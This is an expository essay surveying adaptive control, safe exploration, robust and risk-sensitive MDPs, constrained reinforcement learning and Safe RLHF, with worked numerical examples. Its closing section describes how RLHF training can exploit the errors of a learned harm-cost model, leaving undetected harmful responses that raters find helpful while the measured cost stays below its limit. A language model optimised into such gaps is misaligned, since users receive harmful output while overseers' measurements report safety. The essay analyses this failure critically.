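Adaptive control drops the interval and keeps the formula. It began in the 1950s with autopilots, because the dynamics of an aircraft change with altitude and speed and no fixed gain suited the whole range. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the basic mechanism to Whitaker and colleagues in 1958. The engineer specifies a reference model that behaves as the aircraft should. The error $e$ is the difference between the two outputs, and the "MIT rule" changes each controller parameter $\theta$ in the direction that reduces the squared error:

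$$\dot\theta = -k\, e\, \frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta}$$

The dot stands for the rate of change. This is gradient descent on a running machine, and it can make the machine unstable, especially when the adjustment lags behind the error. From the 1960s on, researchers therefore derived the adjustment from a Lyapunov function instead. Take the small system in continuous time, $\dot x = ax + u$, with no bound on $a$ at all, and let the gain grow whenever the state is away from zero:

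$$u = -kx, \qquad \dot k = \gamma x^2$$

Here $\gamma$ is the speed of adaptation. The function

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\gamma}(k - a - 1)^2$$

then changes at the rate $-x^2$, so it decreases until the state reaches zero. The engineer cannot compute $V$, which contains the unknown $a$, but such a function exists for every $a$, and that is enough for the proof.

The law stabilises the system without identifying $a$. If $a = 5$, $\gamma = 1$ and the system starts at $x = 0.3$ with zero gain, the gain ends up near 10, although any gain above 5 would have been enough. Vernade and colleagues consider it a notable achievement that many adaptive controllers regulate a system well without the persistent excitation needed for accurate estimates.

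The proof says little about the journey. In this example the state first climbs to 5 and only then returns. For positive $a$ and an initial gain of zero, the peak is

$$\sqrt{x_0^2 + a^2/\gamma}$$

so the limit $|x| \le 1$ holds only if $\gamma$ is large enough for the true $a$. With $\gamma = 100$ the peak is 0.58 for $a = 5$, but 2.02 for $a = 20$. To choose $\gamma$ safely, the engineer needs a bound on $a$, which is the interval again. The law also relies on knowing which way the input pushes, since with the sign reversed a growing gain would drive the state away faster. In the general version that Vernade and colleagues present, the engineer must know the directions in which the actions work, and must assume that some setting of the gains would reproduce the reference model exactly.

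The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) dates the first full stability proofs for discrete-time adaptive controllers to the end of the 1970s, and these proofs held only under ideal conditions. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that by 1982 Rohrs and colleagues had pointed out that neither the gradient rules nor the Lyapunov-based ones were robust to bounded disturbances and unmodelled dynamics, meaning behaviour of the machine that the formula leaves out.

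A small constant disturbance keeps $x$ slightly away from zero, so the gain $k$ keeps rising. This is harmless in the formula, where a higher gain only makes the system more stable. But if the real actuator responds through two successive lags of 0.05 seconds each, and $a = 5$ per second, any gain above 22.5 destabilises the loop. The recorded error keeps shrinking before the drift becomes dangerous. Eventually the gain passes 22.5 and the oscillations grow, which raises the gain further.

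The repairs reintroduce prior knowledge about the system. Projection, for example, keeps the parameters within bounds the engineer sets in advance. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that projection keeps all signals bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics, and demonstrates this on Rohrs's counterexample. Other methods stop adapting when the error is small, or make the command signal vary enough to keep the estimates accurate. Vernade and colleagues add that projection and similar mechanisms can leave a residual error whose size depends on unknown quantities, though some recent designs avoid this.

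### Probing and caution

Recht's nominal control is known in adaptive control as certainty equivalence. The classic example is Åström and Wittenmark's self-tuning regulator of 1973. Such a controller learns only from the data its ordinary inputs happen to produce. Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum had already argued that an optimal controller of an uncertain system must both probe the system to learn how it behaves and act cautiously while it doesn't know. He called this dual control.

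The two can be combined exactly. As Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019) recount in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, Richard Bellman proposed enlarging the state to include the controller's current knowledge, expressed as a probability distribution over the unknown parameters. Each action then changes both the physical state and the controller's knowledge, and dynamic programming weighs both effects, so the controller probes exactly when the expected benefit of the information outweighs the control performance lost by probing.

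With the wide interval, a cautious controller that treats ±3 as permanent cannot plan beyond the first step from 0.3, because the state might reach 1, and from there an uncertainty of 3 could carry it to 3.1. A dual controller accounts for the first step shrinking the uncertainty to 1/3, which makes the longer plan safe. More generally, the Stanford slides criticize cautious methods as often too conservative because they ignore the information they will gain, and call certainty equivalence risky.

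For one unknown number, the enlarged state consists of $x$ and the two ends of the interval, which a computer handles easily. A linear system with four states and one input has 20 unknown numbers. With ten possible values for each, there are $10^{20}$ candidate systems, and the state of knowledge includes a probability for each. This growth is Bellman's "curse of dimensionality". Matni and colleagues describe how attempts to approximate the calculation eventually became modern reinforcement learning. The exploration problem of reinforcement learning is thus Feldbaum's problem, usually without his requirement that the controller be cautious.

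### When even the formula is not enough

One might expect that a controller with the right formula and enough data can stabilise any system. Guo surveys results that contradict this. Consider

$$y' = \theta f(y) + u + w$$

where the engineer knows $f$, which grows like $|y|^b$, and does not know the number $\theta$. The noise $w$ is Gaussian. If $b$ is below 4, a controller that estimates $\theta$ by least squares stabilises the system. If $b$ is 4 or more, every feedback law fails with positive probability, and the state then escapes faster than exponentially.

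A rough calculation explains the number 4. As in the linear example, one observation at state $y$ reveals $\theta$ to within about $1/|y|^b$, taking the noise to be of size 1. At the next state the system multiplies this error by the new $|y|^b$. Each state is therefore about as large as the previous state divided by the one before it, raised to the power $b$. With $b = 3$ and a start at 10 and 100, the sequence continues 1,000, 1,000, 1, which brings the state back to the size of the noise. With $b = 4$ it continues $10^4$, $10^8$, $10^{16}$. The estimates improve at every step, but not fast enough to stop the growth. Guo points out that without noise, control would be trivial for any $b$. With several unknown parameters the controller can handle only slower growth, and with many, any growth faster than linear can be too fast for it.

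If the engineer does not even have a formula, some other assumption has to connect what the learner has seen with what it hasn't. The usual one is smoothness. Let $x' = f(x) + u + w$ with $f$ unknown, except that for some constant $c$

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,|x - y| + c$$

The slope $L$ limits how fast the function $f$ can change, apart from jumps of bounded size, so once the learner has visited $y$, it knows roughly what $f$ does nearby. The controller that Guo describes estimates $f$ by its value at the nearest visited state and steers towards the middle of the range it has visited. For a single state, Xie and Guo proved that some controller keeps the state bounded for every such function if $L$ is below $\tfrac{3}{2} + \sqrt{2}$, about 2.91, and that no controller can if $L$ is at or above that value.

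How this extends to several states remained open for a long time. In the abstract of her May 2026 conference lecture, *Some Fundamental Limitations of Learning for Dynamics and Control*, Necmiye Ozay described the understanding of such limits as "lagging". In August, *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) settled the question for systems in which every state can influence every other and the controller has an input for each. Liu treats control as a game against an opponent who chooses the function during the game, subject only to the slope bound. For every number of states $d$, there is a critical slope. If the bound is below it, a single controller stabilises all the functions without knowing $L$ or the size of the disturbance. If the bound is at or above it, then for every controller there is some function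 that drives the state to infinity, even without disturbances.

The critical slope is at least 1.4 for two states, less than 1.141 for a hundred, and less than 1.01975 for a thousand. For large $d$ it is close to

$$1 + \frac{\log d}{2d}$$

If $L$ is below 1, the state stays bounded without control, because each step shrinks large deviations. So in a system with a thousand states, learning by feedback raises the largest tolerable slope by less than 2 per cent compared with no control. This is a worst case over all functions with the given slope, most of which do not resemble the dynamics of a real machine. Still, when a system has many states, knowing only that its dynamics are smooth is a poor substitute for knowing the physics.

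Acting more often helps, because the state has less time to move between decisions. For a scalar continuous-time system whose growth has slope $L$, sampled every $h$ seconds, Guo reports that stabilisation is possible if $Lh$ is below $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ and impossible if it is above 7.53. With $L = 10$ per second, a controller that acts every 0.13 seconds can stabilise the system, but one that acts every 0.8 seconds cannot.

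These results guarantee only that the state stays bounded, without saying by how much. To enforce a limit such as $|x| \le 1$, the learner needs a numerical bound on the slope. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, use such a bound to guarantee that a learner never enters an unsafe state while it explores. Someone has to supply this bound, and measurements alone cannot confirm it, since a function can always have a spike between two measured points.

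### Nothing but experience

If the smoothness assumption is removed too, a learner may have no information about an action it has never tried. Suppose the action is pulling a lever that releases a store of rewards in one possible world and destroys the machine in another, and the two worlds are otherwise identical. Until the learner pulls the lever, its records have the same probabilities in both worlds, so the probability $p$ that it ever pulls the lever is also the same. If the designer accepts at most a 1 per cent risk of destruction, $p$ can be at most 0.01, and the learner will miss the rewards with probability at least 0.99 in the harmless world. A better algorithm or a longer run can't improve this bound, because no record made before the first pull contains information about what the lever does.

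A learner with no outside knowledge can therefore recognise an irreversible danger only by entering it. Ahmadi and colleagues note the same problem for dynamical systems. They have to assume an initial uncertainty set because, for any starting point, one can imagine dynamics that quickly leave the safe region. Warning signs do not remove the need for outside knowledge. Many machines shake before they break, but a learner that backs off when the machine shakes is relying on the belief that shaking precedes breaking, and it cannot have learned that from breakages of its own.

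Methods for safe exploration rely on beliefs of this kind. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) notes that its method and the earlier ones that stay safe throughout training all use some notion of similarity between state-action pairs. Some methods assume that the transitions or the safety function are regular, so they can use Gaussian processes, a statistical method for modelling unknown functions, to extrapolate from safe states to their neighbours. Others start from a probability distribution over environments.

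Recorded data from an expert do not remove the difficulty. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs two systems, each with its own expert, and gives the learner too little data to tell them apart. Both systems are stable without control, so a learner that did nothing would be safe, but it would not be imitating the expert. Any policy that tries to imitate the expert makes one of the two systems unstable, and small errors then grow exponentially. The argument depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. A learner that knew them could avoid the problem, though perhaps only with a great deal of computation.

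Even when safety is not at stake, performance depends on prior assumptions. In *Fundamental Limitations of Data-Driven Control*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure a controller computed from data by its expected extra cost compared with a controller designed for the true system. They derive a lower bound on this extra cost, averaged over all the systems under consideration, and find a "waterbed" effect, in which a controller that beats the bound for some systems must do worse than the bound for others. Their warm-up example is estimating a number between −1 and 1 from a single measurement with noise variance 0.5. Summed over the interval, the squared error is 1.0 when the measurement is taken as the estimate and 0.667 when the estimate is always zero, so in this example knowing the interval helps more than having the measurement. Combining the two reduces the error to 0.392, close to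 the lower bound of 0.372.

### Being able to return

Many theorems about exploration rule out irreversible mistakes by assuming that the MDP is ergodic, which means that from any state some policy eventually leads to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, paraphrase this as a world in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They object that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption although most physical systems violate it, as a helicopter does when it crashes and cannot fly again.

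Their alternative is to make the learner preserve the possibility of return. The learner has a home state $s_0$ and a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. It follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until somebody recalls it at a random time $T$, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy exists with

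$$\Pr_{\beta,\,\pi_o,\,\pi_r}\big(\text{the learner gets from } s_T \text{ back to } s_0\big) \ge \delta$$

The probability covers both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about which MDP is real. A higher $\delta$ is safer.

Moldovan and Abbeel show why some simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of safe states is not enough, because an action that carries a small risk may be acceptable once but fatal if the learner repeats it forever. It is also not enough for a way back to exist in every possible MDP. If the way back is on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half, a learner that can't tell which MDP is real may go the wrong way. The average model can also be misleading. Suppose a gate is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a learner that keeps trying is almost certain to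 get through, but in reality it has an even chance of being locked out for good.

Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method exists unless P = NP. The proof encodes 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes at least one term true in every clause of a list, where each clause has three terms. To get home, the learner must pass one barrier per clause. Each barrier has three doors, one for each term, and a door opens only if its term is true. The learner doesn't know the values and considers all combinations equally likely. It has some chance of getting home exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution.

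Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It replaces the belief with the average model and subtracts a penalty wherever the transitions are uncertain, which gives a lower bound on the probability of returning. It first computes the best policy for returning, then the most informative exploration policy that satisfies the stricter condition. In their grid-world example, the method overestimates the probability of failure by a factor of two, so it rules out some trips that would be safe enough.

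Moldovan and Abbeel tested this in a simulation of a rover on two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily drive into a crater and never get out. They measured exploration by how much the entropy (uncertainty) of the rover's height map fell over 15,000 steps. The fall was 7,680 at $\delta = 0.98$, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. Without a safety constraint, it was only 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint of 0.98 computed from the average model did as badly. Caution can thus help a learner find out more where mistakes are permanent, although exploration fell as the safety level rose from 0.70 to 0.98.

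The rover's belief about the terrain came from satellite height maps accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and its designers specified which slopes it could climb, so its caution was not learned from experience. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) obtains a similar guarantee of return with less computation, and it also requires the designer to know a set of safe states at the start.

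Returnability also covers only one kind of harm. A robot can run over a dog and still satisfy the criterion by returning home. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the designer add other constraints, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a prescribed set of states and actions, or a minimum expected total reward.

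## How do worst cases and safety limits enter a Markov decision process?

Robust control starts from a set of models and a list of limits. Both have counterparts in MDPs, and a problem with a single decision is enough to compare them. A delivery robot can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route pays 10 if the robot arrives and −100 if it crashes, and the slow route always pays 3. The designer's best guess at the crash probability $p$ on the fast route is 0.05, but it could be as high as 0.1. The expected return of the fast route is

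$$10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

or 4.5 at the best guess and −1 at the upper end. A program that maximises expected return under the best guess therefore takes the fast route and crashes on one trip in twenty. It would change its mind only if $p$ rose above 7/110, about 0.064.

Researchers have mostly changed this outcome by changing the objective. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) groups these changes into worst-case, risk-sensitive and constrained criteria, plus a few others borrowed from finance.

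### The robust Bellman equation

A robust MDP has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition probabilities instead of a single table, and the program maximises the return it can guarantee:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

This is the game from robust control, with rewards in place of costs and an imaginary opponent who picks the probabilities. In the robot example, the opponent sets $p$ to 0.1, which makes the fast route worth −1, so the slow route, worth 3, is better.

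Over many steps, trying every table of probabilities against every policy is hopeless. An ordinary MDP avoids such a search by working backwards from the last step, and under one condition a robust MDP can do the same. Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the possible next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. Fix the program's later behaviour, and write $v(s')$ for the return from $s'$ onwards, which depends on the probabilities that the opponent chooses for later steps. The worst case for the present action is

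$$\min_{p,\ \text{later choices}}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

No $p(s')$ is negative, so the sum is smallest when every $v(s')$ is as small as possible. If the choice of $p$ now leaves the opponent's later options untouched, the opponent can reach all those minima whatever $p$ is. The minimum over later choices then moves inside the brackets. The program takes the best action against it, which gives the robust Bellman equation:

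$$V_t(s) = \max_a\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

When the horizon is infinite, the same $V$ appears on both sides of the equation. Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses at $V$ multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to a single solution.

Satia and Lave studied MDPs with uncertain probabilities in 1973. The modern theory dates from two independent 2005 papers, Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* and one by Iyengar. Iyengar's earlier report, *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), contains the proof sketched above and names the condition the proof needs, rectangularity.

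### Why the uncertainty has to be independent

A set is rectangular if the opponent can choose the probabilities in each state independently of its choices in other states. In the stricter version, its choices for different actions in the same state are also independent. A rectangular set of tables is a product of smaller sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

In practice, the uncertainty in one state is often linked to the uncertainty in another. Suppose the fast route has two exposed stretches, and the wind makes one or the other dangerous depending on its direction. The crash probability is $q$ on the first stretch and $0.05 - q$ on the second, with $q$ anywhere between 0 and 0.05. The total crash probability is at most 0.05 for any $q$, so the fast route is worth at least 4.5 and the robot should take it. A rectangular set ignores the link between the stretches. It lets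 the opponent assign 0.05 to both, which raises the total to 0.0975 and lowers the value to −0.73. The robot then takes the slow route to guard against both stretches being at their most dangerous at once, which cannot happen.

The calculation is still safe because the rectangular set contains every real possibility, along with a few impossible ones. But it lowers performance, and the loss grows as more states share a cause. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, describe rectangularity as both the condition that makes robust MDPs tractable and a known source of conservatism.

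Without rectangularity, even evaluating one fixed policy can be intractable. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves that computing the policy's worst-case return is NP-hard for general convex sets. The proof, adapted from Goh and colleagues, uses a map of towns and roads on which a traveller earns a reward for each visit to the home town. The opponent tries to keep the traveller away from home by setting the travel probabilities, but the probabilities leading into each town must also sum to 1. This constraint links the probabilities at different towns, so the set is not rectangular. The return reaches its lowest conceivable value exactly when some round trip visits every town once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is a classic NP-hard problem. Grand-Clément also shows that rectangularity is in a sense the weakest assumption under which the Bellman equation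 gives the right answer for all rewards, starting states and discount factors.

One compromise limits how many times per run the opponent may depart from the nominal model. If each stretch is nominally safe and the opponent may raise the crash probability to 0.05 only once, the fast route is worth 4.5 again. Adding the number of departures so far to the state restores a Bellman equation, but the robot then has to know that number, and it usually can't determine it from its position.

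The derivation also lets the opponent choose new probabilities at every step, although most unknown probabilities are fixed. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui build the set as though the probabilities were fixed, because that makes them easier to estimate, but plan as though they could change, because that makes planning easier. The resulting plan is cautious. With discounting, the difference between the guarantees for fixed and changing probabilities vanishes as the horizon grows.

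Another consequence is that a robust policy may gain nothing from learning. Grand-Clément gives an example in which a program repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but which is which is unknown. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and guarantees 2.37. A policy that tosses once and remembers the result guarantees 4.29. If the set is widened so that one action succeeds with any probability $q$ between 0 and 1 and the other with $1-q$, the opponent can pick $q = 0.5$. There is then nothing to discover, and every policy earns 2.37. Grand-Clément proves more generally that for closed, convex, rectangular sets, some policy without memory is always optimal. Feldbaum's dual controller did better by taking into account that its uncertainty would shrink, whereas a robust MDP keeps the same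 set throughout unless someone outside the calculation replaces it.

### Where the set comes from

Nilim and El Ghaoui build the set from counted transitions. If a fraction $f$ of $n$ recorded trips on the fast route ended in a crash, the set keeps every $p$ that makes the record reasonably likely:

$$n\left[f \log\frac{f}{p} + (1-f)\log\frac{1-f}{1-p}\right] \le 1.92$$

The bracketed term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and 1.92 is the usual large-sample threshold for 95 per cent confidence. With six crashes in 120 trips, the set contains crash probabilities from about 0.02 to 0.1, which could explain the designer's upper end. More trips at the same crash rate would narrow the set, but its upper end falls below the break-even point of 0.064 only after about 1,150 trips and 57 crashes. Until then, the robot takes the slow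 route under the worst-case criterion.

When there are many possible next states, Nilim and El Ghaoui prefer such divergence sets to a separate interval for each probability. They think intervals describe statistical error poorly and lead to very conservative policies. The inner minimisation reduces to a search over one variable, so they report that robustness adds "practically no extra computing cost".

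If the set contains the true probabilities with probability 0.95, the policy's true return is at least the computed worst case with probability at least 0.95. This requires the set to contain all the true probabilities at once. If each of 100 state-action pairs has its own 95 per cent set, built from independent data, the probability that all the sets are correct is only 0.6 per cent. Each set would need a confidence level of about 99.95 per cent for all of them to be correct with 95 per cent probability. The confidence level also does not cover changes after the data were recorded, such as a winter that the 120 trips did not include.

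### A price on risk

A designer who trusts the best guess may still dislike crashes more than the expected return does. Risk-sensitive criteria add a parameter $\beta$ for this dislike. Its sign is a trap. García and Fernández first define positive $\beta$ as aversion to risk and then, on the same page, give a formula in which negative $\beta$ is averse. With positive $\beta$ for aversion, the convention in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), the exponential objective for a return $R$ is

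$$U_\beta(R) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}(R)$$

where the approximation holds for small $\beta$. The exponential gives bad returns extra weight. At $\beta = 0.01$, the fast route is worth 0.45 instead of 4.5, so the robot takes the slow one. The two routes tie at about $\beta = 0.0045$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the value of the fast route falls towards −100, the worst outcome that can occur.

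The objective has a second form that connects it to robust MDPs:

$$U_\beta(R) = \min_{Q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)\right\}$$

Here $P$ is the nominal distribution, $Q$ is any other, and KL is the divergence between them. The opponent is back, this time without a fixed set. It may choose any probabilities, but the further it strays from the nominal model, the more it has to pay. At $\beta = 0.0045$ it raises the crash probability from 0.05 to 0.079. That lowers the expected return to 1.26, the opponent pays 1.74, and the total is 3.00, the value of the slow route. Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, shows that over many steps the payment splits into one divergence per transition, so the problem keeps a Bellman equation. (The formula printed there multiplies the divergence by the risk parameter where it should divide.)

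Osogami proves a similar result for conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Using it at every step amounts to a robust MDP in which the opponent may multiply each nominal probability by up to $1/\alpha$. Risk aversion can therefore lead to the same decisions as uncertainty about the model. For the robot, averaging over the worst half of outcomes doubles the crash probability to 0.1, so the fast route is worth −1, the same as for the designer who was unsure about $p$.

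They are still different kinds of knowledge, because the designer can base a set on 120 recorded trips, but no record determines $\beta$. In both equivalences, the opponent can only reweight events that have nonzero probability in the nominal model, so risk aversion doesn't protect against dangers the designer forgot to include. If the model gives a crash probability of zero, the opponent cannot raise it, and even an extremely risk-averse program takes the fast route.

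García and Fernández mention that optimal policies for the exponential criterion can depend on time. With discounting, a crash at step $t$ enters the exponent with weight $\beta\gamma^t$, so the criterion is less sensitive to later risks. They also consider the lack of general model-free algorithms a serious obstacle, although Borkar developed a version of Q-learning. Grand-Clément points out that applying a risk measure at each step can assign different values to two policies with the same distribution of total return because they receive their rewards at different times. Under fairly general assumptions, the exponential measure and its limiting cases are the only measures that keep a Bellman equation and avoid this defect.

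### A limit on expected cost

A constrained MDP maximises the expected return under a Level I limit $d$ on the expected total cost $C$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$$

Let the cost be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and let the limit be 0.02. A robot that randomly takes the fast route on a fraction $x$ of its trips crashes with probability $0.05x$. The limit allows $x$ to be at most 0.4, which gives a value of $0.4 \cdot 4.5 + 0.6 \cdot 3 = 3.6$. The fast route alone exceeds the limit and the slow route alone has a value of only 3, so the best policy has to randomise, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

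The robot now meets its safety constraint but still crashes on one trip in fifty. Over 100 trips, the probability of at least one crash is 87 per cent. This may be what the designer wanted if a crash only dents parcels, but if a crash can kill someone, the constraint is the wrong one even when the robot satisfies it perfectly.

To solve larger problems, the usual method turns the limit into a price. The Lagrangian charges $\lambda$ per unit of cost:

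$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d\big)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary MDP with the reward $r - \lambda c$. The program maximises over $\pi$, and a second procedure searches for the $\lambda \ge 0$ that minimises this maximum. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, shows that under suitable conditions there is no duality gap, so penalising $c$ with the best $\lambda$ gives the same optimal value as limiting it. In the example, going fast gains 1.5 and adds 0.05 to the crash probability, so the best $\lambda$ is $1.5/0.05 = 30$. With this $\lambda$, each route is worth 3, and adding back $30 \cdot 0.02$ gives 3.6.

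The right price doesn't by itself produce the right policy. At 30 the robot is indifferent between the routes, at 29 it always goes fast, and at 31 it always goes slow. Practical algorithms therefore keep adjusting the price, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d)\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier rises by $0.03\eta$ per update while the robot goes fast and falls by $0.02\eta$ while it goes slow. The rises and falls balance if the robot goes fast in two updates out of five, which is the required 40 per cent. But this is an average over successive policies. If a designer stops training and installs the latest policy, the robot will either always go fast or always go slow.

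In 2017 Joshua Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation, which aims to keep every intermediate policy near the limit. At each update, the program estimates how small changes to the policy would affect return and cost. It then takes the most profitable step that stays close to the old policy and keeps the predicted cost below $d$. Their theorem bounds the true cost of the new policy by

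$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\delta$ limits the size of the step, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action in place of the old policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about $1400\,\epsilon$. If the cost per step lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.07. The method was an important step for deep reinforcement learning, but its guarantee is much looser than a strict constraint on cost.

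### While the program is still learning

All the solutions so far describe the final policy, and most assume the best guess, $p = 0.05$. The table gives the expected number of crashes in 100 trips for each solution, including when $p$ is actually 0.1.

| Criterion | Route | Crashes if $p = 0.05$ | Crashes if $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | fast | 5 | 10 |
| Worst case over $p \le 0.1$ | slow | 0 | 0 |
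| Exponential, $\beta = 0.01$ | slow | 0 | 0 |
| Expected crashes at most 0.02 per trip | fast on 40% of trips | 2 | 4 |

If the true $p$ is twice the modelled value, the constrained robot exceeds its limit by a factor of two. The designer can combine the safety limit with the worst case by requiring the limit to hold for every $p$ up to 0.1, which halves the share of fast trips to 20 per cent.

The problem is harder for a program that has to learn $p$ by driving. The worst-case policy is safe from the first trip because someone else already collected the data for its uncertainty set. But it always takes the slow route, so the robot learns nothing about the fast one. If $p$ is actually 0.05, the robot gives up 1.5 per trip for as long as it runs.

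Without a set, a worst-case learner can behave very differently. García and Fernández describe an algorithm by Heger that replaces the average in Q-learning with the worst result seen so far:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat{Q}(s,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\Big)$$

The estimates start high and can only fall. The robot tries both routes, finds that the fast one gives a reward of 10, and keeps taking it until it crashes, which at $p = 0.05$ happens on the twentieth fast trip on average. It then values the fast route at −100 and never takes it again. It would do the same if $p$ were 0.001, even though the fast route's expected reward would then be 9.89. So although this criterion is the most pessimistic, the robot shows no caution before its first crash and is far too cautious afterwards.

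Learning the multiplier that penalizes crashes takes many crashes. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero with a step size of 10, and the robot makes 100 trips per update to estimate its crash rate. The multiplier then rises by about 0.3 per update and needs about 100 updates to reach 30. By then the robot has made 10,000 trips and crashed about 500 times, while the limit allows 200. Later trips never make up for the 300 extra crashes, because the multiplier equals the step size times the accumulated excess and has to stay near 30. A larger step size reduces the excess but makes the multiplier swing more widely. García and Fernández make the general point that constrained criteria do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

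An expected-cost limit can nevertheless hold throughout learning if the program has a safe alternative. Suppose the robot knows that the slow route is safe but knows nothing about the fast one, where $p$ could be as high as 1. If it goes fast on 2 per cent of its trips, its probability of crashing on each trip is at most 0.02, whatever $p$ is. After 59 fast trips without a crash, which take about 3,000 trips in all, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below 0.05, and go fast more often. A limit of zero crashes would rule out even the first fast trip. The expected-cost limit is weaker and so allows exploration, but somebody has to supply the safe route that makes it possible to stay within the limit.

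### A limit learned from human judgements

Constrained MDPs are also used to train language models, where the cost is uncertain, unlike a robot crash, which anyone can recognise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy is the language model, the state is a user's prompt and the action is the response. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its prediction serves as the reward. A single reward combines helpfulness and harmlessness, although the two can conflict.

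*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, trains one model to learn a reward $r$ from judgements of helpfulness and another to learn a cost $c$ from judgements of harm. The language model then maximises the expected reward subject to a limit on the expected cost, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. As in the robot example, training adjusts the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$ together (*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, 2025). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its response.

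The cost model learns from two kinds of judgement. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the loss. For a pair of responses in which raters found $y_w$ more harmful than $y_l$, it is

$$-\log \sigma\big(c(y_w) - c(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, c(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, c(y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score into a probability, and $s$ is 1 for a response that raters labelled unsafe and −1 for a safe one. The first term only teaches the model to rank responses, and adding 100 to every cost would leave it unchanged. The other two terms fix the zero point, so that positive costs mean unsafe and negative costs mean safe. Without them, a limit on the cost would have no meaning.

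Safe responses have negative costs, so they can cancel out unsafe ones, as safe steps did in the earlier expected totals. The costs are also averaged over prompts, so harmless answers about cooking can offset dangerous answers about explosives.

A more basic gap lies between the learned cost and the harm it stands for. Write $h$ for the true harm of a response, on the same scale as $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[h - c]$$

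The constraint limits the first term on the right. The second term is the cost model's error, averaged over the language model's responses after training, and training changes those responses. Suppose the cost model recognises 95 of every 100 harmful responses from the original model. Training can remove responses like those 95 and leave ones like the other five. If raters tend to find the remaining ones helpful, the reward makes them more frequent while the measured cost stays below the limit throughout.

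Measuring the result with a learned cost cannot reveal this error. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of human safety judgements, shows that the costs of a small language model's responses fall after Safe RLHF. A cost model from earlier training supplied those scores, so the fall is stronger evidence that the optimisation worked than that people would find the responses less harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* mentions a successor to Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF, that replaces the limit on the average cost with a high-confidence guarantee. Such a guarantee can account for sampling error, but if it concerns $c$, it does not change $h - c$.

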